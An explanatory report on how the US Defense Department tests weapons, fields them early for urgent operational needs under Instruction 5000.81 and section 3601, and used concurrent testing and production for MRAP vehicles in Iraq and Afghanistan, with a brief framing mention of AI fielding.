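# Urgent operational needs and the fielding of weapons and AI before normal testing

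## How weapons are normally tested before troops use them

An urgent operational need is a combat commander's formal request for equipment without which people may die or a mission may fail. The United States Department of Defense can respond by sending a weapon to war before it has passed the normal tests. Mine-resistant vehicles and roadside-bomb jammers reached Iraq and Afghanistan this way. In 2017 the department moved about as fast with Project Maven, an effort to use image-recognition software in war, and the companies that build the most capable AI models now must also choose between longer testing and earlier release. The risk of skipping or shortening tests depends on what the normal tests would have found.

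The normal process is slow. In June 2025 Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the Pentagon expected 79 major programmes to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability. The average was 10 years for 82 programmes in 2019, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025).

### The ordinary sequence

A programme starts from a requirement, a document that sets out what the weapon must do. The most important figures in it are the key performance parameters, the minimum values the finished system must reach. Contractors build prototypes and complete the design while engineers test it. If the results are good enough, the programme enters low-rate initial production and makes a small first batch, which troops try out in an operational test. The Pentagon decides on full-rate production and general delivery to units only after that test.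 DAU's *Operational Testing*, a Defense Acquisition University web page for Pentagon buyers, gives the same order, with live fire testing running alongside, from single components up to the whole system.

Developmental testing comes first. Contractors and government engineers run it to learn whether the design meets its specification. They do much of it under controlled conditions because an engineer who wants to know why a part overheats, for example, has to keep everything else constant. But the operators in these tests often know the weapon well, and no opponent is trying to defeat them.

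DoD (2024) sets the conditions for operational testing in Instruction 5000.98, its policy on operational and live fire testing. Ordinary military users, trained on the system, operate it in the field against the threats they would meet in war. The items tested must be made with the same parts, tools and manufacturing processes as the full production run, because production can introduce faults that a hand-built prototype doesn't have. Testers then judge whether the system is operationally effective, meaning that a unit equipped with it can carry out its missions against realistic opposition. They also judge whether it is operationally suitable, meaning that the unit can keep it working in the field, which includes reliability, maintenance, safety, training and supply.

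The P-8A Poseidon, a Navy patrol aircraft that hunts submarines, shows why meeting the specification is not enough. Its key performance parameters required it to be reliable, to have radios and self-protection equipment, and to carry a set number of torpedoes and sonobuoys (floating listening devices), but not to find submarines. Because an aircraft could have met every parameter and still failed to find a submarine, the Pentagon's office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) and the Navy's testers built the operational test around measures of submarine hunting instead. Michael Gilmore, then the director, gave this example in DOT&E's *FY 2016 Annual Report* (2016).

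Gilmore's second case was an Army plan to give infantry brigades a set of sensors to warn of enemy activity. The parameters for some of them required only pictures in which a human face was recognisable at a given distance. In a field test, soldiers playing a capable enemy easily spotted the large antennas that sent the pictures back. Many of the sensors met their parameters but were of no use to the troops, and the Army cancelled those parts of the programme. By contrast, the Virginia-class submarine missed two of its parameters but did as well as or better than the older Los Angeles class in every mission area, and Gilmore's office rated it effective and suitable.

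Operational tests don't show what a real warhead would do to a vehicle with soldiers inside, because nobody fires one at an occupied vehicle. Live fire tests fill this gap by firing real warheads at the vehicle without its crew. In the most demanding version, the full-up system-level test, testers attack a complete system carrying the fuel and explosives it would carry in combat. They look first at what would have happened to the people inside, then at whether the system could continue its mission. To test a new missile or shell, they fire it at a realistic target. Component testing starts early, while design changes are still cheap. The Secretary of Defense can waive the full-up test if it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, but must then give Congress another plan for finding out the same things.

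### The rule on full-rate production

Congress has set conditions on the last big decision in the sequence, which is whether to go beyond low-rate production. Under section 4171 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, a major weapon programme may not do so until its initial operational test is complete, the Director has reported to the Secretary of Defense, and the defence committees of Congress have received the report. The Director gives an opinion in the report on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the items are effective and suitable for combat. An assessment based only on computer models, simulation or design documents does not count as the test.

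The section does not require the Director's opinion to be favourable. A programme meets the condition even if the Director reports that the weapon is ineffective. The buyers and the Secretary then make the decision, with Congress informed. The section also restricts production, not use, so the department may send items from the small first batch to a war before the full-rate decision. In that case, the Director must report to the Secretary and Congress as soon as practicable.

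It also covers only major programmes. The middle tier of acquisition is a separate fast route for prototypes and fielding that aims to finish within five years. It is outside the operational test office's formal mandate, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). In February 2026 the office could choose from about 110 active middle-tier efforts and had 15 of them on its oversight list.

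### Who runs the tests, and why one office stands apart

The Army, Navy and Air Force each have an operational test agency that plans and conducts the tests. The agency reports directly to the head of its service, so the programme manager buying the weapon does not command the people who judge it. Robin Locksley, who led the Navy's agency until June 2026, said in a speech that its aim was to "prevent discovery in combat", according to DVIDS's *Operational Test and Evaluation Force hold Change of Office Ceremony*.

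The operational test office, which Gilmore headed from 2009, sits above the service agencies. For a major programme, it approves the test plan in writing before the test may begin, decides how many items the testers need, and analyses the results independently, but it does not run the tests itself. It sends its report to the Secretary and the Pentagon's senior buyers, and Congress must receive the same text. The Secretary may add comments but may not edit the report.

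This arrangement exists because of a conflict of interest. A programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule. The programme pays for the operational test from its own budget, and a bad result means delay, more expense and perhaps cancellation. The service that wants the weapon also has an interest in the result. GAO found that programmes regularly begin with unrealistic business cases, including optimistic assumptions about how the system will perform in tests. When testers then find faults, the schedule slips and the programme blames testing. GAO called testing the "canary in the coal mine", a warning of problems in the programme. The law also bars the contractor's employees from taking part in the operational test of a major weapon, except in jobs they would do for the system in combat.

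Congress created the office in 1983 because of the M-16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun's test failures, according to an August 2026 protest letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, quoted in Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, with projected savings of $300 million a year. By January 2026 the number had recovered to 45. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) records that the office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some of those programmes had finished testing or ended, so the drop overstates the loss of oversight. Still, GAO warned that weapons could now reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", though it had no confirmed case of one. *Pentagon scraps public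 weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported at the end of August 2026 that the public would no longer see the office's findings.

Even at full strength, the office had limited power to stop anything. In his 2016 report, Gilmore said he had advised the Army to cancel a user test of its new air and missile defence system because he thought the system was too immature to be worth testing. The Army went ahead, and the testers could evaluate less than a third of the measures of effectiveness, on which the system performed poorly.

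### Residual risk, and three ways to skip a test

A weapon is still not completely safe after all the planned tests and fixes, and the danger that remains is called residual risk. Gilmore used helmets to explain why testers stop. They learn something new the first time a helmet stops a projectile, but after ten shots at ten helmets, they learn much less from an eleventh.

If testers fire *n* independent shots and every helmet holds, the highest true failure rate consistent with that result, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). After ten shots without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, and an eleventh lowers that limit to 24 per cent. Testers need 59 shots without a failure to bring it below 5 per cent. No number of shots can bring it to zero, so someone in authority has to accept the remaining risk before troops wear the helmets.

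Fielding a weapon early adds to that remainder. When this happens, people often say that the Pentagon "skipped testing", a phrase that covers three different situations.

An **omitted test** is one that nobody runs, before fielding or after it. This can happen without an official waiver. If the Navy had tested the P-8A only against its key performance parameters, nobody would have tested its ability to hunt submarines, and the paperwork would still have looked complete. An omission can also be a reasoned choice. In 2014 Gilmore himself recommended dropping a planned evaluation of an interim version of the F-35 fighter. He expected it to delay work on the next version and to confirm what his office already knew, that the interim version would be of limited military use. The Pentagon's chief buyer agreed. How much an omission matters depends on whether anyone has other evidence on the question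 the test would have answered.

A **deferred test** takes place after troops have begun to use the system. The Pentagon's route for urgent needs defers some testing by design. DoD requires a programme on that route to plan a post-deployment assessment and any remaining live fire testing, and to collect users' complaints in the meantime. Some narrower testing comes first, but until the rest is done, troops carry a risk that nobody has measured. Faults also cost more to fix, because what would have been a change to a drawing is now a retrofit, a change to equipment already in the field.

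An **overridden result** means that testers found the weapon performed badly, but the programme went ahead anyway. Section 4171 allows this because it requires a report but sets no pass mark. The aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* came close to being an example. In 2016 DOT&E estimated that the ship's new arresting gear, which stops landing aircraft, had a less than 0.2 per cent chance of getting through one day of sustained wartime flying without a mission-stopping failure. The Navy still planned to take delivery of the ship in 2017, though delivery comes before combat and the Navy had time to work on the gear. A captain who has that figure can at least plan around it. If the test is omitted or deferred, there is no figure, and the crew may learn of the weakness when an aircraft is trying to land.

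## The urgent needs channel and the law behind it

Two texts govern how the Pentagon answers an urgent operational need. The Department of Defense's *Urgent Capability Acquisition* (Instruction 5000.81, 2019) sets out how officials take a commander's request from approval to delivery and eventual disposal. *Procedures for urgent acquisition and deployment of capabilities* (Section 3601 of Title 10, U.S. Code) lets the Secretary of Defense redirect money and set aside rules when even that process would be too slow. Officials can shorten much of the testing under the instruction, without involving the Secretary.

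### From a commander's request to an approved need

Suppose small drones are attacking American bases in a war, and the radars there can't detect them. The request for something better comes from a combatant command, a headquarters that directs American forces in a region, such as Central Command in the Middle East. The commander, deputy commander or chief of staff has to authorise the request, according to training slides in *Urgent and Emergent* (2014) from AcqNotes, a reference site for defence buyers.

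The command sends the request to the Joint Staff, which supports the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer. A gatekeeper there checks the request, and a board of specialists then reviews it with the Joint Rapid Acquisition Cell, the Pentagon office that coordinates urgent purchases across the services. A senior official in J-8, the Joint Staff's directorate for force structure and resources, then approves the request, sends it to a different process or rejects it. The slides allow 15 days for this. Approval, which the Pentagon calls validation, makes the request a joint urgent operational need, or JUON. Validation confirms that the need is real and urgent, but it is no evidence that any product works, because nobody has chosen one yet.

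Commanders can also request equipment for a conflict that they expect but are not yet fighting. The Pentagon calls this a joint emergent operational need. A more senior board decides on it within 31 days, according to the slides. If only one service has the need, that service validates it. In the Air Force, the Deputy Chief of Staff for strategy, design and requirements validates it under the Department of the Air Force's *Urgent Capability Acquisition* (2025), the service's edition of Instruction 5000.81.

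Once the Joint Staff has validated a joint need, the head of the Joint Rapid Acquisition Cell assigns it to a service or defence agency, which buys the equipment. For the drone problem, that might be the Army. The cell tells the Pentagon's comptroller how much money is needed, then tracks the contract, the deliveries and the equipment's performance in use, and reports any problem that threatens to delay the work.

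### Choosing a product and deciding how much to test

The Army's chief buyer must immediately appoint a programme manager to run the work and a milestone decision authority (here, the decision authority) to make each of the main decisions. The manager starts by turning the request into testable figures, such as the distance at which a sensor must detect a small drone. The Department of Defense asks only for the smallest set of figures that would adequately reduce the gap. *Urgent Capability Acquisition (UCA)*, DAU's guide to this route, quotes the view that an 80 per cent solution in seven or eight weeks is worth much more than a 95 per cent solution in two years.

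Next the manager compares possible solutions, including products already on sale at home or abroad. For each one, the manager must consider the risk of delay, overspending or poor performance, and the risk to the troops who would use it. The manager must also consider the risk to the requesting commander if nothing effective arrives by the commander's deadline. The instruction gives no method for weighing the danger of waiting against the danger of a bad product, and leaves that to the decision authority's judgement. DAU's guide gives a few weeks as the goal for all this planning, with development and production taking months.

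The decision authority then decides whether to begin development. This official first checks whether the Army can field the product within two years and buy it at a fixed price, and whether the product uses proven, available technology and needs no substantial development. The official may grant exceptions to all four conditions. The instruction also caps the programme's estimated cost at $525 million for research, development and testing and $3.065 billion for procurement, both in fiscal 2020 dollars. If the full product would take more than two years, the Army can field a partial or interim version while it continues to develop the full one.

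The decision authority approves the testing approach at the same point. An ordinary programme has a test and evaluation master plan that covers all its testing. An urgent programme generally doesn't need one and can use a short plan that gives the schedule, the kinds of test, the setting and the items required. If the operational test office puts an urgent programme under its oversight, the manager must send the office the operational and live fire test plans for approval 60 days before testing starts, which is four times as long as the Joint Staff has to validate the need. Otherwise, the service approves its own test approach.

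Development always includes some assessment of performance, safety, whether troops can keep the equipment working, and whether it would survive an attack. But the Department of Defense does not require the programme to fix every fault, even every safety fault, before production or deployment. The decision authority consults the users and the officials who validated the need, then decides which faults the programme must fix and which risks to accept. Troops are supposed to work out tactics that reduce those risks. If testers found that the new sensor misses drones in heavy rain, for example, a base could post lookouts whenever it rained.

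At the production decision, the manager presents the results along with plans for training, spare parts and later assessment. The decision authority must determine that the equipment performs satisfactorily, that troops can support it and that it is ready to deploy. If the operational test office oversees the programme, it must concur. This formally gives the office more power than it has over an ordinary major programme, where the law only requires it to report before full-rate production. The Army then ships the sensors with technical data listing known hazards and the accident risks officials have accepted.

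### What happens after delivery

Once the equipment is in use, the programme must assess it again. Under the instruction, an operational test organisation should do this in the field if practical, and otherwise the programme can use feedback from users. A field test compares the equipment with a standard. User feedback covers only the faults people happen to notice, and soldiers may never learn how many drones a sensor missed.

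Within a year of the equipment entering service, the Army must appoint an official to recommend what to do with it. The official considers its performance, its accident record and the long-term need for it, then recommends that the Army scrap it, keep it for the current war, or transfer it to a programme of record, meaning a regular programme with its own budget line. The head of the service has four months from the recommendation to record a decision.

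The service must make a new decision at least every two years to keep equipment for the current war, but the instruction doesn't limit how many times it can renew that decision. A stopgap can therefore stay in use for a long time with only a brief assessment before deployment and some user feedback afterwards. If the equipment moves to a programme of record, the Pentagon has a chance to run the tests it skipped, because the official must also recommend the point at which the equipment enters the normal acquisition system.

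### What the Secretary can set aside under section 3601

The instruction lets officials waive the Pentagon's own rules, but sometimes a statute is in the way, or the money sits in another account. The decision authority can then ask for rapid acquisition authority, the Pentagon's name for the powers in section 3601. Only the Secretary of Defense or the Deputy Secretary can grant it, by making a written determination that the need meets one of the grounds in the law. The U.S. Code, as amended to December 2024, sets these limits:

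| Ground for the determination | Most the Pentagon may spend in a fiscal year | When it must notify the defence committees of Congress |
|---|---|---|
| A documented deficiency has caused combat casualties or is likely to | $200 million | Within 15 days after the determination |
| A documented deficiency affects a current or expected contingency operation and could lead to deaths or critical mission failure | $200 million | At least 10 days before the determination takes effect |
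| A cyber deficiency has led to serious harm through a cyber attack, or is likely to lead to it | $200 million | Within 15 days after the determination |
| A compelling national security need requires a middle-tier project to start at once | $50 million | Within 10 days after using the money |

The limits in section 3601 are far below the instruction's ceiling of $3.065 billion because they apply to the total money that the Secretary can use under these special powers in a year, while the ceiling applies to the size of any one urgent programme. A large programme therefore still needs most of its money from the usual sources. The notice to Congress must identify the equipment, the expected cost and the source of the money, but it need not list the test rules that officials have waived.

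After a determination on any of the first three grounds, the Secretary designates a senior official to get the equipment to the troops as quickly as possible, aiming to award a contract within 15 days. This official may waive any law or regulation on requirements, production and fielding, contract awards, or research, development, test and evaluation. Each waiver needs a written finding that the rule would unnecessarily impede the purchase. The power covers the ordinary statutes on operational and live fire testing, and apparently also the test office's right to concur in the production decision, since that right comes from an instruction.

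The official cannot waive laws that impose civil or criminal penalties, laws on the proper spending of public money, or the requirements of section 3601 itself. Those requirements include an operational assessment, which must follow procedures set by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Even an official who waives every other test rule must therefore have the equipment assessed for its current use. The person who decides on deployment must also receive information about any way the equipment falls short of the original request.

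The section then bars the Pentagon's process from requiring a deficiency found in the assessment "to be the determining factor in deciding whether to deploy". For example, the Pentagon could not have a rule on this route that automatically blocked any drone sensor if more than one in ten of its alarms was false. The person deciding could still read that result, conclude that troops would soon ignore the sensor, and refuse to send it.

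There is a good reason not to fix a pass mark in law. One set before a war can't take account of what the troops have now, and a sensor with many false alarms may be much better than no sensor. But a fixed pass mark also protects an official when a commander is pressing for approval. Without one, the official has to defend a refusal as a personal judgement while soldiers are being killed. The section doesn't require written reasons for deploying equipment with a known fault either, although Instruction 5000.81 does require a memorandum recording the production decision.

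If troops use equipment in combat before its operational testing is complete, the Director must have access to records and data from that use in order to finish the evaluation. The Secretary of Defense decides when and how the Director gets them, so secrecy or the demands of the fighting can delay the evaluation.

In time of war or mobilisation, the President can suspend any provision of the live fire testing law, section 4172 of Title 10. Unlike the Secretary's power under section 3601, which requires a finding about a particular piece of equipment, a suspension by the President could cover every weapon subject to the live fire law.

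### Where the powers came from

The Secretary's authority began with section 806 of the defence act for fiscal 2003, which became law in December 2002, a few months before the invasion of Iraq. It required the Pentagon to write procedures for buying and deploying urgently needed items quickly. In 2004, with roadside bombs killing American troops in Iraq, section 811 of the fiscal 2005 act added the power to waive rules when a shortage of equipment had led to combat deaths, and capped its use at $100 million a year. The Pentagon set up the Joint Rapid Acquisition Cell that year.

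The urgent procedures began as a way to equip troops in combat, but they now also cover some preparation for wars that have not started. Congress wrote them into the permanent code as section 3601 in December 2022 and has since widened them. In December 2023 it allowed the Pentagon to use them to refill American stockpiles after sending weapons to an ally or partner under attack, even if no American commander is short of anything in combat. A companion provision lets the Army, Navy and Air Force secretaries start urgent development work for up to a year, capped at $100 million a year across the department. They need the Secretary of Defense's approval for each determination, but can then issue the waivers themselves.

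### How the middle tier differs

People often confuse the urgent needs channel with the middle tier of acquisition because both are fast and avoid much of the ordinary process. The middle tier comes under section 3602 of Title 10 and has a five-year target. Its rapid prototyping branch builds and demonstrates new designs, and its rapid fielding branch produces designs that already work. Neither branch needs a request from a commander, so if the Army wanted a better drone radar for a possible war four years away, it could start a middle-tier project on its own initiative. DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log* records that the Pentagon issued separate instructions for the two routes a day apart in December 2019.

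Section 3601 connects the urgent procedures to the middle tier. It allows the procedures to cover equipment that the Pentagon could develop or buy through the middle tier, and it provides the $50 million a year for starting middle-tier projects at once. But the power to waive test laws depends on a determination about casualties, a military operation or a cyber attack, so a middle-tier project that gets some of the money does not automatically get the waiver. The justification for skipping a test is also weaker for middle-tier projects, because there may be no one in danger while the equipment is tested.

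### The 2025–2026 changes to validation

Instruction 5000.81 relies on the Joint Staff to validate joint needs under the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), the military's longtime procedure for approving requirements. On 20 August 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered the end of JCIDS, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform memo* (2025). A service official told the outlet that the department could now move a lot faster, but questioned whether it was moving in the right direction.

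The department, by then renamed the Department of War, set out the terms in a memo of 7 November 2025 with the same title as the August order, the Office of the Secretary of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). The memo stopped the Joint Staff's senior requirements board, as far as the law allowed, from validating the services' own requirements and gave that job to the services. It kept the urgent channel. The Joint Staff would continue to receive and rank the combatant commands' needs, and would work with the Joint Rapid Acquisition Cell on a simpler JUON process.

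New Joint Staff rules took effect on 15 January 2026. They left urgent validation much as it was, judging by MHSRS's *The Joint Force Requirements Process (JFRP)* (2026), a set of slides on a military medical research symposium's website. J-8 still had 15 days to validate urgent needs. The slides add targets of one year for fielding a first capability and two years for the full one. For emergent needs, the senior board had 45 days, up from 31 under the older rules, although the reform was meant to speed things up. The targets for those needs were two years and three years. The three-year target doesn't fit easily with Instruction 5000.81, which covers equipment that the Pentagon can field in less than two years. Another revision replaced the January rules in August 2026, so the time limits may have changed again.

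Instruction 5000.81 remained in force after JCIDS was abolished. The Department of the Air Force reprinted its 2019 text word for word in December 2025, including the references to JCIDS, and in mid-2026 DAU still listed it as the governing policy for urgent purchases. The reforms changed the Joint Staff's rules for validating a need but not the instruction, which still lets a decision authority accept known faults and field the equipment.

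## Mine-resistant vehicles: buying, testing and shipping at the same time

In October 2006 Central Command combined two requests from Marine commanders in western Iraq into one joint urgent operational need for 1,185 Mine Resistant Ambush Protected (MRAP) vehicles. An MRAP is an armoured truck with a raised, V-shaped hull that directs the blast of a buried bomb away from the people inside. MRAPs were to replace the Humvee, a light, flat-bottomed truck, on many patrols and convoys. Improvised bombs caused about 75 per cent of casualties in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to GAO's *Rapid Acquisition of Mine Resistant Ambush Protected Vehicles* (2008).

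The purchase soon outgrew the Pentagon's urgent procedures, which at the time covered only smaller programmes. The requirement rose to 7,774 vehicles in May 2007 and 15,374 in September. *Study of the Mine Resistant Ambush Protected (MRAP) Vehicle Program* (Blakeman, Gibbs and Jeyasingam, 2008) describes how the Marine Corps programme office instead followed the ordinary process but produced, tested and fielded the vehicles at the same time, which the Pentagon calls concurrency.

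The Navy's acquisition chief, Delores Etter, wanted the vehicles as fast as possible, but with every mandatory step completed. The programme office asked to skip a formal assessment of technical maturity, arguing that an MRAP was basically an armoured truck. Officials refused, so the office had to get the assessment for a vehicle that troops were already driving in Iraq. The programme therefore postponed most of its tests and skipped few.

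### Few requirements and nine suppliers

The programme required little beyond protection against mines, roadside bombs, small arms and rocket-propelled grenades. *The Study of the Rapid Acquisition Mine Resistant Ambush Protected (MRAP) Vehicle* (Bulkley and Davis, 2013) lists a required speed of 65 miles an hour on paved roads but only 5 off-road. Suppliers could offer any design that met the minimum figures, as long as they delivered test vehicles within 60 days of receiving a contract. The deadline ruled out designs that needed long development, and most bidders adapted one that was about 30 years old.

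No single company could build enough vehicles. Ten companies bid, and in January 2007 the Marine Corps gave contracts to nine of them. It bought at least four vehicles from each for testing. It could order up to 4,100 vehicles a year from any one company, roughly the whole requirement at that point, but it did not guarantee any of them a production order. It offered a $100,000 bonus for each test vehicle that arrived early, and it tested the vehicles in the order they arrived.

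In February 2007, before those tests began, the Marine Corps ordered another 395 vehicles from the five companies it considered low-risk. Blakeman and colleagues say the programme manager accepted this risk deliberately. Two of the five, Oshkosh and Protected Vehicles, failed the first phase of testing. The Pentagon had bought 160 vehicles from them for $23 million and could not send any to the war. The other three passed, and they had already begun to build up their production lines.

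The paper assessment was a poor guide to which designs would pass. Three of the five low-risk companies got through the first phase, and so did two of the other four. One of those two, Navistar, became the largest supplier, although the reviewers had marked it down for its new design and lack of experience with armoured vehicles. If the Marine Corps had relied on the assessment and ordered thousands of vehicles before testing, the loss could have been far larger than $23 million.

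The companies delivered their vehicles without radios, navigation equipment or bomb jammers. Each service bought its own equipment, and a Navy centre in Charleston, South Carolina, installed it. This kept the suppliers' job simple, but the centre had to work out 27 main configurations and check that the devices did not interfere with each other. The first ten vehicles waited almost 14 days and then took another 14 to finish. By March 2008 the average vehicle spent less than ten days at the centre, including less than two for the installation. In April the centre completed 1,157 vehicles.

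### What each test phase examined

Phase one began in March 2007 at Aberdeen Proving Ground, an Army test site in Maryland. About 90 per cent of it concerned survivability, and the rest covered how the vehicles drove. A platoon of soldiers and a platoon of Marines, all with operational experience, also tried the vehicles. To pass, a design had to show no deficiencies in survivability, but it could have minor ones in driving and in the user trial. The services had not yet decided which radios and jammers to install, so the testers used equivalent weights instead and could not check whether the electronics would work together.

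The testers had several copies of each design, so they could blow up one while they drove another. Most programmes have so few prototypes that the driving tests have to come first. Aberdeen also spent $12 million on its survivability ranges and tripled its testing capacity between December 2006 and March 2007.

Five of the nine companies remained as suppliers after phase one. One had not delivered its test vehicles in time. Three others, Oshkosh, Textron and Protected Vehicles, were eliminated for shortfalls in protection, driving performance and usefulness on missions, as the operational test office recorded in the fiscal 2007 edition of DOD's *Mine Resistant Ambush Protected (MRAP) Vehicles*.

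In phase two the testers raised the level of attack from the minimum requirement to the level the Pentagon wanted. They also drove the vehicles further, examined safety and included the radios and other electronics. In phase three they ran the full-up live fire tests and added the newer weapons that insurgents had begun to use. They also tested for nearby lightning strikes, electromagnetic pulse and decontamination after a nuclear, biological or chemical attack. Each vehicle in the phase three driving tests had to travel 12,000 miles.

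The four operational tests took place at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona between October 2007 and June 2008. Ordinary troops carried out missions modelled on those in Iraq and Afghanistan.

The table lists these phases alongside the running totals of vehicles. The order figures come from Bulkley and Davis. The production figures and most of the phase dates come from *Defense Acquisitions*, the testimony that Sullivan (2009), a GAO director, gave to a House panel.

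| Date | State of testing | Vehicles ordered | Vehicles built |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of February 2007 | Phase one about to begin | 772 | 10 |
| End of June 2007 | Phase one complete | 3,898 | 200 |
| End of October 2007 | Operational tests begun; phases two and three under way | 8,948 | 1,278 |
| End of April 2008 | Phase two due to be complete | about 14,200 | 7,970 |
| End of June 2008 | Last operational test complete | about 14,200 | 9,946 |
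| End of September 2008 | All testing of the first six models complete | 15,868 | 12,959 |

Phase one tested whether the vehicles would protect their crews. When it ended, the companies had built only about 5 per cent of the vehicles on order, so they could still have changed nearly all of them if the tests had revealed a serious weakness in the armour. The operational tests, which showed whether units could keep the vehicles running, ended much later, when the companies had built 70 per cent of the order.

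In the fiscal 2008 edition of DOD's *Mine Resistant Ambush Protected (MRAP) Vehicles*, the operational test office rated all six models effective, and survivable against the threats in the requirement. It rated two of them, the RG-33L and the RG-31, not operationally suitable because they were unreliable, and the RG-33L was also hard to tow. The Army's evaluators, however, rated every model suitable with limitations.

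By May 2008 the Marine Corps had ordered about 2,800 vehicles from the two companies that made the RG-33L and the RG-31, although some were other versions. In July it ordered 773 more RG-31s of a newer type for Afghanistan, where it wanted a smaller vehicle that handled better off-road. The test office published its ratings too late to influence those purchases, but the ratings could still help the services decide what to repair and which models to keep after the war.

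### Mass production in low-rate lots

The MRAP programme stayed within the legal limit on full-rate production by buying vehicles in lots, each approved by officials as low-rate initial production. That stage normally covers about a tenth of the total purchase. Under these approvals, manufacturers produced more than 1,400 vehicles in February 2008. By the end of May, they had built or had contracts for 14,146 of the 15,374 vehicles the Pentagon then planned to buy, and officials had not made a decision on full-rate production.

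The limit therefore barely affected when orders were placed. Congress had no operational test report yet, but it knew about the program. It had voted more than $22 billion for the vehicles by then, and some members were pressing the Pentagon to buy them faster.

### Time, numbers and cost

The programme awarded its first contract in November 2006, without competition, to Force Protection, which already had a production line running. The company delivered the first vehicles in February 2007, and troops in Iraq received their first MRAPs from the programme in April, while phase one was still under way. Sullivan counts 21 months from the request that Marines in Iraq made in February 2005 to the first contract.

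By July 2009 the companies had built 16,204 vehicles, and 13,848 were in the two war zones. Procurement funding stood at about $22.7 billion, mostly from emergency war budgets. Further orders, many for a lighter all-terrain model for Afghanistan, brought the total to 27,740 vehicles before production ended in October 2012. Bulkley and Davis's yearly figures for development and procurement add up to about $40 billion through fiscal 2018, including spending that was still planned when they wrote. They put the average cost of an MRAP with its government equipment at about $1.5 million, compared with $360,000 for the Humvee it replaced.

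### What the auditors and testers concluded

In July 2008, GAO accepted that buying, testing and shipping the vehicles at the same time had given the troops something they urgently needed, but found that it had also increased the risks to performance, maintenance and cost. Driving tests had revealed shortcomings in reliability, handling and safety in every supplier's vehicles. If the companies changed a design on the production line, the services might have to retrofit thousands of trucks already delivered and test the new design.

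Maintenance was a problem because the programme had planned for a small fleet with a short life. The original contracts provided one company technician for every ten vehicles. By 2008 the Pentagon expected to keep more than 15,000 vehicles for up to 15 years, and the five suppliers' designs had few parts in common. The Pentagon had approved a baseline with an upper limit of almost $29 billion for development and production, but had no estimate of the cost of running the fleet. GAO noted that development and production typically make up only about 28 per cent of a weapon's lifetime cost.

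Fifteen months later, Sullivan told Congress that the approach had succeeded, with very good results overall on schedule and performance. He based this on the speed of delivery, the minimum requirements the vehicles had met, the views of Pentagon officials and a survey of more than 300 soldiers. He did not estimate the number of lives saved. He also repeated most of the warnings from 2008. The programme had met its goals, but the services still didn't know what the fleet would cost them.

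The operational test office accepted that the war made speed necessary. But according to DOD's fiscal 2008 account, it objected that the programme had bought and fielded the vehicles after minimal testing, which left little chance to improve the designs before troops used them. A year earlier, the office had advised the Pentagon to balance speed against the need to find and fix significant faults before deployment. The production figures support the objection, at least for reliability and handling faults, some of which troops later encountered on the road.

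### Why concurrency was workable here

The most important reason was that the technology was old. South African engineers had developed the V-shaped hull decades earlier, and American bomb-disposal and route-clearance teams had used small numbers of such vehicles in Iraq and Afghanistan since 2003. The idea was already known to work, so the programme only had to check that each company had built it properly, which testers could do in weeks by setting off explosives at a test range. Sullivan considered this the biggest difference between the MRAP and most other programmes, which begin with requirements that existing technology cannot meet.

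Having several suppliers limited the damage from any one failure. When Oshkosh's vehicle failed, the programme could move its orders to companies whose vehicles had passed. A fault in one company's axle or door was also unlikely to affect the whole fleet. But the services needed five sets of spare parts, manuals and training courses.

It also helped that mechanics could correct many of the faults after delivery by bolting on armour or replacing the suspension. The programme added armour in Iraq when insurgents turned to bombs that fire a slug of metal through a vehicle's side. But retrofits took trucks away from the troops and could be expensive. Bulkley and Davis list new suspensions for two versions of Navistar's vehicle at about $143,000 and $168,000 each. Extra armour also made the trucks heavier, which could make them handle worse.

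In May 2007 Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the mine-resistant vehicle programme the Pentagon's highest acquisition priority, and in June he gave it a "DX" rating, which required suppliers to fill its orders ahead of almost all other work. One subcontractor used the rating to get welding equipment and a laser cutter within weeks instead of months. Even with the rating, tyre makers lacked the capacity to supply the planned 1,196 vehicles a month, so the Pentagon paid $4 million for extra moulds at Michelin and brought in Goodyear as a second supplier.

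Sullivan thought other programmes could copy the MRAP programme's simple requirements, proven technology, competition and use of the government to install equipment, but not its priority or nearly unlimited money. Aberdeen had to take staff from other programmes to test the MRAPs, and some of those programmes had to change their schedules.

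## What went wrong with the mine-resistant vehicles in use

Troops in Iraq and Afghanistan discovered some of the MRAPs' weaknesses. The trucks rolled over, sometimes into water, and most were poor at crossing open country, which mattered more in Afghanistan than in Iraq. The Pentagon knew about both problems from the start, at least in outline. Some designs also protected their crews much less well than others against large bombs. The Pentagon learned this because its operational test office insisted on a harder test.

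### Rollovers

The raised hull that protects an MRAP's crew also makes the truck easier to tip over. Engineers measure this with the static stability factor, *T* / 2*H*, where *T* is the track width (the distance between the left and right wheels) and *H* is the height of the centre of gravity. The result is roughly the sideways force, as a fraction of the vehicle's weight, that would tip it over.

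A basic Humvee is about 6 feet tall, with wheels about 6 feet apart. The Caiman, one of the larger MRAPs, is 9 feet tall, with wheels roughly 7 feet apart. If the centre of gravity is at 45 per cent of the height in both, it is 2.7 feet up in the Humvee and 4.05 feet up in the Caiman. Dividing the distance between the wheels by twice that height gives a factor of 1.11 for the Humvee and 0.86 for the Caiman. On a side slope, the Humvee would tip at about 48 degrees and the Caiman at about 41. Real vehicles tip sooner because their springs and tyres give way on the lower side, and the true figures depend on the load. But the Caiman's extra foot of width clearly doesn't make up for its three extra feet of height.

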